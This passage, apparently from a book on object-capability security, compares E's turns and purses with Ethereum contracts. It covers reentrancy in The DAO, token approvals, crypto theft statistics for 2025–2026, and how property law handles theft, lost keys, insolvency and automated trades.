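Ethereum has the busy market that Agoric lacked. Since 2015 people have put billions of dollars into contracts that anyone can call, and thieves have found many ways to steal that money. Ethereum's designers did not build it on object capabilities, so its thefts offer a rough test of what E's methods would have added. Those methods would have stopped some famous kinds of theft, including the kind that led Ethereum to split in two in 2016, but would have done much less to prevent the thefts that cost the most in 2025 and 2026.

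### How a contract keeps balances

Every Ethereum account has an address and a balance in ether, the network's currency. A person controls an ordinary account with a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. Code controls a contract's account, and the contract can also keep records, such as a table of how much ether it owes each depositor. The network ensures that a transfer neither creates nor destroys ether, but it does not check that the contract's table matches the ether the contract holds.

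Contracts can call one another. The caller pauses while the other contract's code runs, then resumes where it stopped. Sending ether to a contract also counts as a call, so the recipient's code can run before the sender's has finished. The network processes transactions one at a time, and a failed transaction changes no balances except to deduct its fee. A transaction therefore resembles one of E's turns, in that nothing outside it can interrupt it. But it can run code from many contracts written by strangers, each calling directly into the next.

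### Plan interference

*Concurrency Among Strangers* (Miller, Tribble and Shapiro, 2005) described the danger of such calls a decade before Ethereum opened. It treats a program as a plan that relies on its author's assumptions about what will stay the same while it runs. Plan interference occurs when one program's actions break the assumptions of another that is partway through its work. Encapsulation limits this interference but does not rule it out.

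Their example is a bank account that notifies two other programs, a finance application and a spreadsheet, whenever its balance changes. Suppose the balance falls from 500 dollars to 80. The account first notifies the finance application, which immediately deposits 300 dollars. That deposit triggers a second round of notices, and both programs receive the new balance of 380. The account then finishes the first round by sending the spreadsheet the outdated balance of 80, so the spreadsheet shows 80 dollars when the account holds 380.

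The interference happens because the account directly calls somebody else's code in the middle of a job, even though nobody is malicious and only one piece of code runs at a time. If the account uses eventual sends instead, its notices wait in a queue until it has finished, and the spreadsheet receives 80 and then 380.

### Ten ether, paid three times

On Ethereum, the same mistake can give away money. A simple bank contract might hold 100 ether, of which it owes 10 to Mallory, a thief, and 90 to other people. Its `withdraw` operation looks up the caller's balance, sends the caller that much ether, and then sets the balance to zero.

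Mallory deposits and withdraws through her own contract, which responds to an incoming payment by calling `withdraw` again. This second call, an example of reentrancy, runs before the bank reaches the line that sets her balance to zero, so the bank reads a balance of 10 and pays again.

| Step | Mallory's recorded balance | Ether in the bank | Ether in Mallory's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 10 | 100 | 0 |
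| The first call pays | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| The second call, inside the first, pays | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| The third call, inside the second, pays | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Mallory's contract stops, and all three calls finish | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The bank's table still records 90 ether owed to the other depositors, but only 70 remain. The example stops after three calls for brevity, but Mallory could have emptied the bank with ten.

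In 2016 thousands of people put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a contract. Members could leave by splitting off their share into a new fund. The code for a split sent the member a payment before it cleared the member's balance. On 17 June an attacker used that payment to restart the split repeatedly and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a new fund.

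The DAO's rules kept the new fund from paying anything out for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a change to the network's software that moved the ether to a contract where The DAO's investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite the results of a contract, and kept running the old version as Ethereum Classic.

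### What turns would have changed

If the bank and Mallory's contract ran in separate vats, they could reach each other only by eventual sends. In a single turn, the bank would look up Mallory's 10 ether, queue a payment of 10 and set her balance to zero. Her code might receive the payment before that turn ended, but its request for a second withdrawal would wait in the bank's queue until afterwards, when her balance would be zero. The bank would lose no money even if its programmer put the payment before the balance update, as The DAO's did.

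That protection depends on the vats being separate. In a shared vat, a bank that called Mallory's code directly would be as exposed as The DAO. A programmer can also bring the problem back by spreading one job over several turns. If the bank reduces Mallory's balance only after the payment has gone through, the payment leaves in one turn and the balance changes in a later one. Mallory can then send two withdrawal requests together, and the bank can process both while her recorded balance is still 10, and pay her 20. The safe design reduces the balance first and restores it if the payment fails. Ethereum can restore the balance automatically, because a failed transaction leaves the balances unchanged, but in E the programmer has to write the code for it.

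Information can also go out of date between turns. Miller and colleagues move their spreadsheet to another machine, where it must request the balance in one message and subscribe to later changes in another. If the balance changes between the two messages, the spreadsheet misses the change. They fix this by having the account send every new subscriber the current balance. The problem can be more costly for a lending contract, which may request the price of some collateral, receive a price of 100, and issue the loan after the price has dropped to 60.

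They leave the programmer to decide how much work belongs in one turn, and they admit that an object in an endless loop stops every other object in its vat. Ethereum handles this better by charging a fee for each step of a computation and halting the computation when the fee runs out.

Direct calls also make flash loans possible, in which someone borrows a large sum, uses it and repays it within one Ethereum transaction. The lender needs no collateral because the network undoes the loan if it isn't repaid. Honest traders use these loans to profit from price differences, and thieves use them to fund attacks. If the lender and the exchange were in separate vats, the loan would take several turns and the lender would need some other security. This would make some attacks harder for thieves without money of their own, but it would also hinder honest traders.

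### Permission by address

A typical Ethereum token, such as a stablecoin, is a contract with a table of addresses and balances. When it receives a call to move tokens, the contract checks which address the call came from. This is an access control list, and it has the weakness that Hardy found in the Tymshare compiler. Permission is tied to the caller's identity, regardless of the call's purpose or who prompted it.

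Suppose Alice has 5,000 dollar tokens and wants to spend 100 of them at an exchange, which is also a contract. Under the common ERC-20 standard, a plain transfer does not notify the exchange of the payment or its purpose. So Alice calls `approve` on the token contract, naming the exchange and an amount, and the exchange then calls `transferFrom` to take the tokens from her balance. Each approval costs a fee, so exchanges have often asked users for one unlimited approval. If Alice grants one, it lasts until she cancels it and covers tokens she receives years later.

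Any flaw in the exchange now puts all 5,000 tokens at risk. In July 2024 thieves took more than $10 million from users of LI.FI, a service that routes trades through other exchanges. One of its contracts let callers choose which contract it called next and what message it sent. The thieves had it call token contracts with messages that transferred users' tokens to the thieves. Those users had approved LI.FI's contract to move their tokens, so the token contracts accepted its calls and made the transfers. LI.FI's contract was a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file.

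With purses, Alice would put 100 dollars into a new purse and send the exchange a reference to it. The exchange could lose those 100 dollars but could not reach the other 4,900 in her main purse. Even a thief who could make the exchange send any message to any object it held could not reach them, because neither the thief nor the exchange would have a reference to the main purse.

If Alice approves exactly 100 tokens, the most she can lose is 100 on either system. Her approval is also safer than a purse in one way, because only the exchange's address can use it, while anyone who copies the reference to a purse can spend what is in it. A capability system also doesn't stop a lazy programmer from asking Alice for her main purse. But capabilities do change which choice is easiest. Passing a small purse is the ordinary way to pay, whereas on Ethereum the most convenient approval has been the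 unlimited one.

Neither design protects people who cannot tell what they are agreeing to. In December 2021, thieves altered the website of BadgerDAO, an investment service, so that it prompted visitors to let the thieves' address spend their tokens. The thieves took about $120 million. In a capability system, an altered website could just as easily prompt visitors to hand over their purses.

### Ethereum's own repairs

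Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, still lets contracts call each other directly, so its programmers rely on conventions to protect themselves. The best-known is "checks-effects-interactions", in which a contract first checks the request, then updates its own records, and only then calls other contracts. If the bank set Mallory's balance to zero before paying her, her second call would fail. Van Cutsem likens this convention to the rule of using only eventual sends with untrusted parties. Both have the same purpose, but the Solidity programmer must get the order right in every operation, including operations that share a balance.

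Another repair is a lock. The contract sets a flag when a call begins, refuses further calls while the flag is set, and clears it when the call ends. Because the lock refuses calls instead of making them wait, two contracts cannot get stuck waiting for each other, which is the usual problem with locks. But the lock protects only the operations that use it, so a different contract can still read the bank's balances while they are half updated and act on them. A compiler bug can also disable the lock. In July 2023 thieves took tens of millions of dollars from trading pools on the exchange Curve. The pools' programmers had used locks correctly, but some versions of the compiler for their language, Vyper, had produced locks that did not work.

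For a time, many programmers relied on the fee system for protection. Solidity's standard ways of sending ether gave the recipient's code a fee allowance too small to do much more than record the payment. In 2019 a network upgrade raised the fee for reading stored data, and the allowance became too small for some harmless recipients to accept ether. Security firms then began to advise against these ways of sending it.

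Wallets now let users change an unlimited approval request to an exact amount, and some tokens accept signed permits that expire. Since 2025, a feature called EIP-7702 has let an ordinary account run a contract's code, so Alice can approve 100 tokens and spend them in one transaction, leaving no approval behind. But thieves can now also ask people to authorise malicious code, which then controls the whole account.

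### Money that programs cannot copy

Facebook's engineers designed the language Move for the currency project Libra. The project failed, but the blockchains Sui and Aptos use versions of the language. In Solidity a token balance is a number in a table, and the programmer has to make sure that a payment subtracts from one balance what it adds to another. In Move a coin can be a value of a type that programs cannot copy or silently discard. A function that receives such a coin has to store it, pass it on, or return it to the module that defined the type. Only that module can create or destroy coins of that type. The network checks that a program follows these rules before accepting it.

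Move provides some of the same protections as the mint. It also rejects code that would lose track of a coin, whereas the mint's money supply shrinks whenever programs lose track of a purse. People can still send Move coins to an address that nobody controls. Sui has also borrowed directly from capabilities. Whoever creates a currency there receives an object called a treasury cap, and the function that makes new coins requires it, so the holder can keep, give away or lock up the power to mint.

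Move's original rules also made reentrancy very hard. A module could call only modules that already existed when its author published it, so a bank's code could not call a contract that Mallory wrote afterwards. Aptos later allowed more flexible calls and added a runtime check to block reentry.

None of this protected Cetus, the largest exchange on Sui, which lost a reported $260 million in May 2025, according to CoinGeek (2025). A function in a mathematics library should have rejected numbers too large to calculate with, but let some through. The thief could therefore deposit almost nothing, receive credit for an enormous share of a trading pool, and withdraw other people's coins. The theft broke none of Move's rules, because a type system for coins does not check whether the code correctly calculated how many coins Cetus owed to whom. The 20-line mint does check for numbers that are too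 large, but only because its programmers thought to write the check, and Cetus's programmers had also written one, which was faulty.

### Where the money went

Firms that track thefts disagree about the totals and classify the causes differently, but their figures all show that thieves took most of the money without exploiting a flaw in a contract. The headline figures do not separate reentrancy or approvals from other flaws in code.

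CertiK, a blockchain security firm, counted $2.47 billion in losses in the first half of 2025, of which $1.45 billion came from one theft at the exchange Bybit. Fortune (2025) reported that the Bybit theft accounted for roughly 40% of the money stolen in the whole year, and that three attacks accounted for more than two thirds. Bybit's staff had approved the transaction themselves. The attackers had altered the web page the staff used so that it displayed a routine transfer while the staff signed away control of a wallet.

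Cointelegraph's *Crypto hack losses down 37% in Q3 as tactics shift to wallets* reproduces later CertiK figures that list flaws in code separately. The newsletter Unchained reports a breakdown by the security firm Blockaid for the first half of 2026. Blockaid's category of operational attacks includes stolen keys and passwords, and break-ins to the systems that sign transactions or run bridges, which move assets between blockchains. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) gives CertiK's count for that month.

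The broadest figure for losses from crypto hacks is $8.84 billion for January to November. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) attributes it to the security company Immunefi, but the site's articles are machine-written. The figure is plausible, because another firm, PeckShield, had counted $8.6 billion by the end of October, according to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026).

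| Period | Count by | Total lost | Cause singled out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | CertiK | $803 million | Flaws in code: $272 million | 34% |
| July to September 2025 | CertiK | $509 million | Flaws in code: $78 million | 15% |
| January to June 2026 | Blockaid | $1.1 billion | Operational attacks: $789 million | 74% |
| January to November 2026 | Immunefi | $8.84 billion | Infrastructure and keys: $7.3 billion | 83% |
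| November 2026 | CertiK | $268 million | Wallet breaches: $208 million | 77% |

One theft dominates the figures for 2026. On 29 October attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, another exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update* says that they got into part of the exchange's internal systems through an engineer's laptop and submitted withdrawals from there. Binance found no sign of a leaked wallet key, according to the update. *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* (Smith, 2026) adds that the incident involved malicious EIP-7702 authorisations. These can't explain the whole theft, because the attackers also took bitcoin and XRP, whose networks lack that feature.

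### How much could capabilities have saved?

Capabilities would not have prevented thefts that use stolen keys. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a trading service that divided its signing key among 150 validators, required 100 of them for a signature, and changed the key every three days. The thief's transaction still carried a valid signature. A capability sent between machines is also a secret that a thief can copy and use. At best, purses limit how much a thief can take with each secret.

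Price manipulation is different because the contract does what its author intended, but with a false price. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes an attacker who forged a price update that made a small amount of collateral appear to be worth billions, then borrowed against it. Capabilities could ensure that only the price service's object can update the price. But Hydration's prices came from outside its own blockchain, where no language can make references unforgeable, so security depends on checking the message properly.

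White's *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* describes an attack that required no forgery. The vault's pricing formula ignored collateral below a set amount, so attackers made small deposits that it didn't count, swapped them for the vault's stablecoins, and cashed out at a rising price until they had taken nearly all of its $3.43 million. Separate turns might have denied the attackers their flash loans, but would not have fixed the formula.

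Some thefts exploit faulty business logic. SlowMist's database of thefts records one from October 2026 at a lending pool called TranchePool. When the date changed at midnight, the code treated a scheduled repayment as if it had arrived. This restored about $1 million of credit, and the attacker borrowed the same sum twice. The attacker was allowed to call the operations involved. Tighter control over who held which reference would not have helped, because the lending rules were wrong.

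The share of losses that capabilities would have prevented can be roughly capped for six months in the middle of 2025. CertiK attributed $350 million of the $1.31 billion lost in that period, or 27%, to flaws in code. If that figure includes Cetus at the reported $260 million, the other flaws account for about $90 million, or 7% of all losses. Some of those must have been bad pricing and bad logic, so turns and purses would have prevented less than 7%. Thefts through approvals add something to the share, since thieves often trick people into granting them, but the tallies may count those thefts as phishing. CoinGeek reports $410 million lost to phishing in the first half of 2025, but that figure also includes people who gave away their private keys. A reasonable guess is that capabilities would have prevented a few percent of all losses in 2025. The share for 2026 is probably no higher, because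 so much of the total came from Binance.

That guess understates the value of capabilities for two reasons. It is based on the amount of money stolen, but Blockaid found that attacks on contracts were more numerous than operational attacks, though smaller. It also measures what capabilities would add now, after Ethereum's programmers have had ten years to learn other ways to guard against reentrancy. In 2016, turns would have prevented the theft that did the most damage to Ethereum. CertiK also finds that a growing proportion of the contracts under attack are more than a year old. A safer language would not have required their programmers to know the right habits when they wrote them.

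A defender of capabilities could also cite the Binance theft as a failure of least authority inside a company. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers found an access token on a wallet engineer's device, which let them install software on Binance's internal systems. From there they reached the service that signs transfers and bypassed the normal withdrawal process. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that they "may have hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money". If the service signed requests because of where they came from, it was relying on ambient authority.

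A signing service that held only a purse with enough for the next hour's withdrawals could not have paid out $6.3 billion. But an ordinary spending limit could have given Binance the same protection without a change of programming language.

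## What can legal property do that a capability cannot?

A blockchain accepts a valid instruction from anyone who can produce one, so the thieves who robbed Binance could spend what they took. Lawyers distinguish possession, which is control of a thing, from title, which is the right to it. A theft victim keeps title even while the thief has possession. Capability systems have no built-in counterpart to title. If a thief copies Alice's reference to a purse and empties the purse, the issuer's records show only that the units are now in another purse.

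*Digital Assets* summarises a 2023 report by the Law Commission, which proposes law reforms for England and Wales. It explains that title is valuable because property rights can in principle be enforced against anyone, while other rights can be enforced only against someone who has taken on a duty. Capabilities also bind strangers, but only on machines that enforce them. Alice's creditors, her heirs and the tax office may all have legal claims to her purse, but nothing in the purse enforces those claims.

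Programmers can imitate many legal rules, but they usually have to give someone the power to act without the current holder's consent.

| Event | What the law does | Nearest software version | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The victim keeps title | The issuer freezes or returns the units | The issuer |
| Mistaken payment | The payer can often recover it | Payments stay reversible for a time | Whoever rules on cancellations |
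| Honest purchase from a thief | Protects buyers of money, but usually not of goods | Every buyer keeps what they receive | The issuer, to record the transfer |
| Lost key | The owner keeps title | Chosen guardians replace the key | The guardians |
| Death | An executor pays debts and heirs | Heirs gain access after a long silence | Whoever runs the timer |
| Insolvency | Creditors share what is left, in a fixed order | Each customer has a separate purse | The issuer, and a court for other claims |
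| Secured loan | The lender ranks ahead of other creditors | Escrow holds the asset | Whoever reports a default |
| Tax | The bill depends on the person's affairs | The issuer deducts a share of each payment | The issuer |
| Court order | Officials can seize the asset | A special key can move it | The keyholder |

### Theft, mistakes and honest buyers

The Law Commission's full 2023 report points out that someone who steals a digital asset, or receives it through a fundamental mistake, gets the same factual control over it as an honest buyer, so only the law distinguishes between them.

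Victims still have to find someone to sue, and several of the English cases in the report were brought against "Persons Unknown". Victims also have to prove where the asset went. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), the High Court accepted that a stablecoin was property, but a fraud victim lost his claim against an exchange because he could not show that his coins had reached it.

An issuer could act faster by adding an operation to the mint that moves units out of a purse without the holder's consent. The issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins can already freeze the coins at any address. After the Cetus theft, the operators of the Sui network refused to process the thief's transactions, then voted to recover about $162 million. But if an issuer has such a power, sellers can no longer be sure of keeping what they receive, and anyone who steals the power can take units from every holder.

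Mistakes are easier to limit in advance than to correct afterwards. Alice's separate payment purse already limits how much she can send by accident, and a delay before payments became final would let her cancel. Bob would have to hold the goods until the payment was final, and somebody would have to settle disputed cancellations. Szabo (1997) observed in *Contracts with Bearer* that software has trouble telling a mistake from a fraud. A person who presents an already cancelled digital certificate may be cheating or resending a message that seemed to get lost. Szabo called the problem "often intractable due to the subjectivity of intent".

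The law itself sometimes favours the current holder. Normally nobody can pass on a better title than they have, so the buyer of a stolen bicycle must usually give it back. Money is an exception, because trade would slow down if every shopkeeper had to investigate every banknote. In *Miller v Race* (1758), an English court protected an innkeeper who had honestly accepted a stolen banknote. The Law Commission concluded that courts could develop a similar rule for crypto-tokens.

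American states have put such a rule into legislation. Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026) reports that Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt with their own changes, took effect in New York on 3 June 2026. Article 12 covers "controllable electronic records", which include bitcoin and ether. The section *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible* (2025) protects a "qualifying purchaser" from other people's property claims. The New York State Senate's text defines this as someone who gains control of the record, gives value for it, acts in good faith and has no notice of a competing claim.

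A deposit at the mint protects an honest Bob just as well, but it equally protects a buyer who knows the units are stolen, because a program cannot test for good faith.

Article 12 also addresses a question about Tallon's pebbles. Transferring a pebble destroys it and creates another, so it is unclear whether a victim's property has moved or ceased to exist. Respondents to the Law Commission disagreed about the same question for crypto-tokens. New York's section avoids it by barring lawsuits against a qualifying purchaser if they rest on a claim to a different record, so a victim cannot pursue an honest buyer of the new pebble by claiming the old one.

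### Lost keys and death

Someone who loses the key to a safe still owns what is inside and can hire a locksmith. Someone who loses the private key to their bitcoin also keeps title, but nobody can move the bitcoin without the key. Tulip Trading, a company associated with Craig Wright, said it had lost the keys to billions of dollars' worth of bitcoin in a hack. It sued Bitcoin's developers, arguing that they had a duty to write software that would restore its access. In 2023 the Court of Appeal decided that the argument deserved a trial. The case ended in 2024 without a trial, after another judge had rejected Wright's claim to have invented Bitcoin. If the lawsuit had succeeded, the developers would have gained an override that Bitcoin's users never agreed to give them.

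Some wallets offer "social recovery", in which the owner names guardians, perhaps five friends, any three of whom can together replace a lost key. Any three can also collude to take the money. An issuer that knew its customers could reissue a lost purse, much as companies replace lost share certificates, but it would first have to check who was asking, which capabilities were supposed to make unnecessary.

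An owner who has died cannot help. Alice could adapt Miller's dead man's switch to give her daughter access to a purse if Alice fails to check in for a year, but the switch would also go off if Alice spent that year in a coma. An executor can wait for a death certificate, pay Alice's debts before her heirs, and deal with a son who contests the will. A program could wait for a signed notice from a registrar of deaths, but it would depend on the registrar and still have no way to discover the debts.

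### Insolvency and loans

When a company fails, people whose assets it held in trust can take them back, while ordinary creditors share what remains. Control of the keys does not determine which group a customer is in. In 2020 a New Zealand court found that Cryptopia, a failed exchange, had held its customers' coins in trust. In 2023 a US bankruptcy judge found that the lender Celsius owned about $4.2 billion of crypto in its interest-paying accounts, because customers had accepted terms that transferred title. Both companies had controlled the coins, but their legal arrangements with customers differed.

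Capabilities could prevent some of these disputes. If customers kept their own purses with the issuer and handed an exchange only enough for the next trade, the exchange would hold little for its creditors to dispute. Customers would still need the law if the issuer failed.

Insolvency law can also undo payments that the company has already made. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee can often recover money that favoured creditors received in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. An issuer could imitate this only by keeping payments reversible for 90 days, which would make its currency nearly useless in shops. Ashurst's *UKJT releases Legal Statement on Digital Assets and English Insolvency Law* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which publishes guidance on technology and English law, expects ordinary insolvency powers to apply to digital assets.

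A mortgage lets a family live in the house that secures their loan, but the usual software loan locks up the collateral, as Inter Protocol's vaults did. Capabilities can let the borrower keep using collateral that is useful without being spent, such as a database. The lender keeps the full reference and gives the borrower a caretaker that permits queries but not a sale. If the borrower defaults, the lender switches the caretaker off. Somebody must still decide what counts as a default, and the arrangement cannot rank the lender's claim against those of the borrower's other creditors.

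Legal priority rules rank competing claims to an asset, but they used to depend on names. The Transactional Lawyer (2022), a legal newsletter, explained that a lender who wanted to find earlier claims on some bitcoin had to know who had owned it before, and the blockchain does not record owners' names. The newsletter summarised Article 12 as ranking a lender with control of the asset ahead of one without. Legislators moved towards this capability rule because a register of names worked badly for assets that circulate without them. The Law Commission found English law inadequate for crypto collateral and asked the government to design a new system for it.

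### Tax and court orders

The issuer could easily program a flat tax on payments by changing `deposit` to send 1 percent of every payment to the treasury's purse. Income tax is much harder because it depends on where a person lives, everything they earned that year and what they paid for the things they sold. The issuer has information only about purses in its own currency. Governments therefore rely on companies that know their customers. Since January 2026, crypto exchanges in the UK and the EU have had to collect tax information about their customers.

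Control alone would also be an unfair basis for tax. Anyone can send tokens to a stranger's address, and the Law Commission warned that the recipient might face tax or even criminal consequences for assets they knew nothing about. It concluded that courts should consider intention as well as control.

A court order works if somebody has the power to obey it. In 2022 a thief took about $320 million from the blockchain bridge Wormhole and later put some of it into vaults managed through a service called Oasis. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered the company behind Oasis to help recover the assets, and the company used its administrators' power over the vault software to move them out. It said it could do this only because of a flaw in that power that it had not known about. The flaw helped the victim, but a thief who found it first might have used it to steal from the vaults.

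Tornado Cash had no such administrator. The software pools deposits on Ethereum so that observers cannot easily match withdrawals to depositors. Each depositor gets a secret, and anyone who has it can withdraw the money, much as with a reference to a purse. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the pools, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Two years later the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money, and six users sued.

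In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could block only property, and that property must be capable of being owned. Nobody could own the unchangeable contracts, because nobody could alter them, remove them or keep anyone else from using them. Even under sanctions, the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money. The programs were also not contracts in the legal sense, because there was no second party for a user to agree with. Willett rejected the lower court's comparison to a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

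The ruling did not decide who owned the ether in the pools. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* says that the ruling may not apply to services whose organisers keep some control. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Van Loon leaves the designer of a mint with a trade-off over whether the issuer can change its 20 lines of code. If the issuer can change the code, users must trust the issuer, but a court can order the issuer to act. Making the code unchangeable protects users from the issuer, but leaves the victim of a theft with nobody who can return the money.

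### Which digital things count as property?

English lawyers traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as bicycles, and things in action, such as debts, which a person can enforce only by a legal claim. Bitcoin fits neither group. Under the UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since 2 December 2025, a thing can be property even if it fits neither group. The Act has one operative sentence and does not list which things qualify. The Law Commission had advised leaving that decision to the courts, which had already begun to treat crypto-tokens as property. The European Audiovisual Observatory expects the Act to confirm that owners can seek injunctions and damages, and that prosecutors can charge thieves.

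The Law Commission suggested asking whether a thing is "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use necessarily interferes with another's. An ordinary digital file fails this test because people can copy it. A plain reference probably fails too, while units in a purse pass. Miller and colleagues drew the same distinction between references and money. If the issuer has promised to redeem the units for dollars, their holder may also have an ordinary debt claim, which English law recognised as property long before the Act.

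Article 12 relies on control, which IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025) describes as a functional equivalent of possession. Under New York's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a person has control if they can enjoy substantially all of the record's benefit, have the exclusive power to keep others from doing so and to transfer it, and can readily show that they have these powers, for which a cryptographic key is enough.

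Here, two people who share a power can both hold it exclusively, and a power can be exclusive even if a program may take the asset away. But if Bob can move some coins only with Carol's approval, while Carol can move them alone, Bob's power is not exclusive. Even a person with control may have no right to the asset, because other law determines who acquired it.

The Law Commission asked for a panel of experts instead of defining control in legislation, because the technology keeps changing. The panel's guidance appeared on 19 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026). The UKJT's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* describes how people control assets in practice, partly to help courts identify the owner, who may not be the person in control.

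### What capabilities do better

Legal rights are expensive to create and enforce. A lease for a hundred database queries would not be worth a lawyer's fee, but a programmer can easily put that limit in a forwarding object and set a different one for each user. The 101st query fails, so the owner does not have to discover a breach, identify who committed it or pay for a lawsuit. This is often the only protection available for small transactions, because suing over ten dollars costs more than ten dollars.

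Capabilities also work the same way on both sides of a border. The UK's Act extends to England and Wales and Northern Ireland, but not to Scotland. Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026) counts more than 30 other American jurisdictions that have adopted the 2022 model amendments in some form. A purse in Singapore can accept a deposit from New York without anyone deciding which law applies. But if the transfer goes wrong, someone has to decide, and the software doesn't help with that.

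The law is most useful when something happens that nobody planned for, or when the people with a claim never used the software. Legal title does little to help an owner against a thief whom no court can reach, but a purse that holds only an hour's withdrawals limits the loss whoever the thief is.

### Why does the law limit the kinds of property?

Alice can write a reference that works only on Mondays, or one that stops working if a particular rival acquires it. She can put similar terms into a legal contract, which binds the people who agree to it, but she generally cannot turn them into a new kind of property right that binds later buyers. Property rights are limited to a short list of standard forms, including ownership, leases and mortgages. Lawyers call this the *numerus clausus*, or "closed number", principle. The UK's Act widens the range of things that people can own but does not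 add new ways of owning them.

Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith gave the best-known defence of the principle in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000). Suppose a hundred people own watches, and one of them sells a friend the right to wear hers on Mondays. If the law treats this right as property, the buyer of any watch must ask whether Mondays are included, even though 99 of the watches have no such restriction. The two friends gain from their deal, but strangers do much of the checking.

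Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman disagreed in *Property, Contract, and Verification* (2002). They thought the main problem was how buyers could verify who held which rights, and that the law addressed it by requiring suitable notice. If notice is easy to give, allowing more kinds of property rights does less harm.

Software can make notice very easy. Dave's program can check the terms of a thousand covered calls as easily as one. But encapsulation deliberately hides an object's inner workings, so Dave's program gets only the information that the object or its issuer provides. Even when the code is public, buyers must foresee which unusual features matter.

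One such feature caused a theft in 2020. Most Ethereum tokens deliver the full amount sent, but a token called STA destroyed 1 percent of every transfer. A trading pool on the exchange Balancer recorded each transfer as if the full amount had arrived. An attacker traded back and forth until the pool had almost no STA left and priced the remainder extremely high. The attacker then used tiny amounts of STA to buy the pool's other assets, worth about $500,000. The token had worked as its designers intended. As in the watch example, the burden fell on others, because programmers of other exchanges now had to check for a kind of token that most of them had never planned to support.

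Programmers have responded by standardising. Ethereum permits any kind of token, but most traders want one that follows ERC-20, because their wallets and exchanges already handle it. ERC-20 fixes the names of the operations more firmly than their effects, so STA could offer the right operations and still behave in a way Balancer was not built to handle. *Ledgers and law in the blockchain* (Dupont and Maurer, 2015) describes a stricter standard for paper records. In the 1970s, the British Virgin Islands replaced handwritten and typed property deeds with printed ledger sheets, whose fixed rows and columns left less room for argument over land than long descriptions had.

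Szabo found a separate drawback to varied rights. His certificates allow "arbitrarily sophisticated rights bundles", but a holder can transfer one privately and cheaply only if many identical ones are in circulation. A certificate for an hour on a particular radio telescope at some time in May could be one of many, but a certificate for five to nine next Sunday is unique, so whoever processes the transfer can easily recognise it.

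### Does the code decide what the parties agreed?

The DAO's terms gave its code priority over any description of the code. Some people concluded that the 2016 attacker had stolen nothing and had only used a feature the investors had overlooked. Others argue that the code is a tool for carrying out an agreement, and that a court can compare the result with what the parties meant.

With older ledgers, people made that comparison. Dupont and Maurer note that the contract and the remedy were outside the account book, and the parties could bring the book to court as evidence. Ethereum seemed to be building both into the ledger, or eliminating the remedy. In their example of a marriage contract written in code, a programming error could cause an accidental divorce.

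*Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks* (Cohney and Hoffman, 2020) argues that courts can and should interpret such programs. Its example is Edgeware, a project whose investors had locked up nearly $300 million in a contract by July 2019. The contract created a new account for each deposit and checked that the account's balance exactly equalled the deposit. Anyone could have made the check fail, and permanently frozen the process, by sending a little money to the next account in advance. A programmer noticed the error before it caused harm. Edgeware's published plan had promised investors protection against attacks, so the plan and the code contradicted each other. But the code was public, so a sophisticated investor could in theory have found the error.

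The leading judgment on automated trades is Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's trading program fell back on a preset price and sold about 309 ether for roughly 10 bitcoin each, around 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

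A court may cancel a contract if one side knew that the other was mistaken about its terms. Programs have no knowledge, so the majority of the Court of Appeal asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the code. He had chosen the price to guard against missing data and had not planned to exploit anybody's mistake, so Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and would have allowed the reversal. The majority reached the same result as the code, but did so by examining a person's state of mind and the exchange's written terms.

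American prosecutors have had mixed success in similar disputes. In 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token on Mango Markets, a lending and trading service, and borrowed about $110 million against it. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation. The judge threw out the convictions in May 2025, two of them because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because Mango Markets had no rule against what he did and prosecutors had not proved that he made any false statement to the service. Two brothers accused of taking $25 million by exploiting the software that orders Ethereum's transactions also argued that they had followed a legitimate trading strategy. Their trial ended without a verdict in November 2025 because the jury could not agree.

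The Eisenberg acquittal depended on the absence of a false statement, so it does not establish that whatever code permits is lawful. Prosecutors might have had a stronger case if the service had made its borrowers promise not to manipulate prices. Such a promise would be an ordinary legal term, enforceable only outside the software.

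## How can a digital right govern a physical thing?

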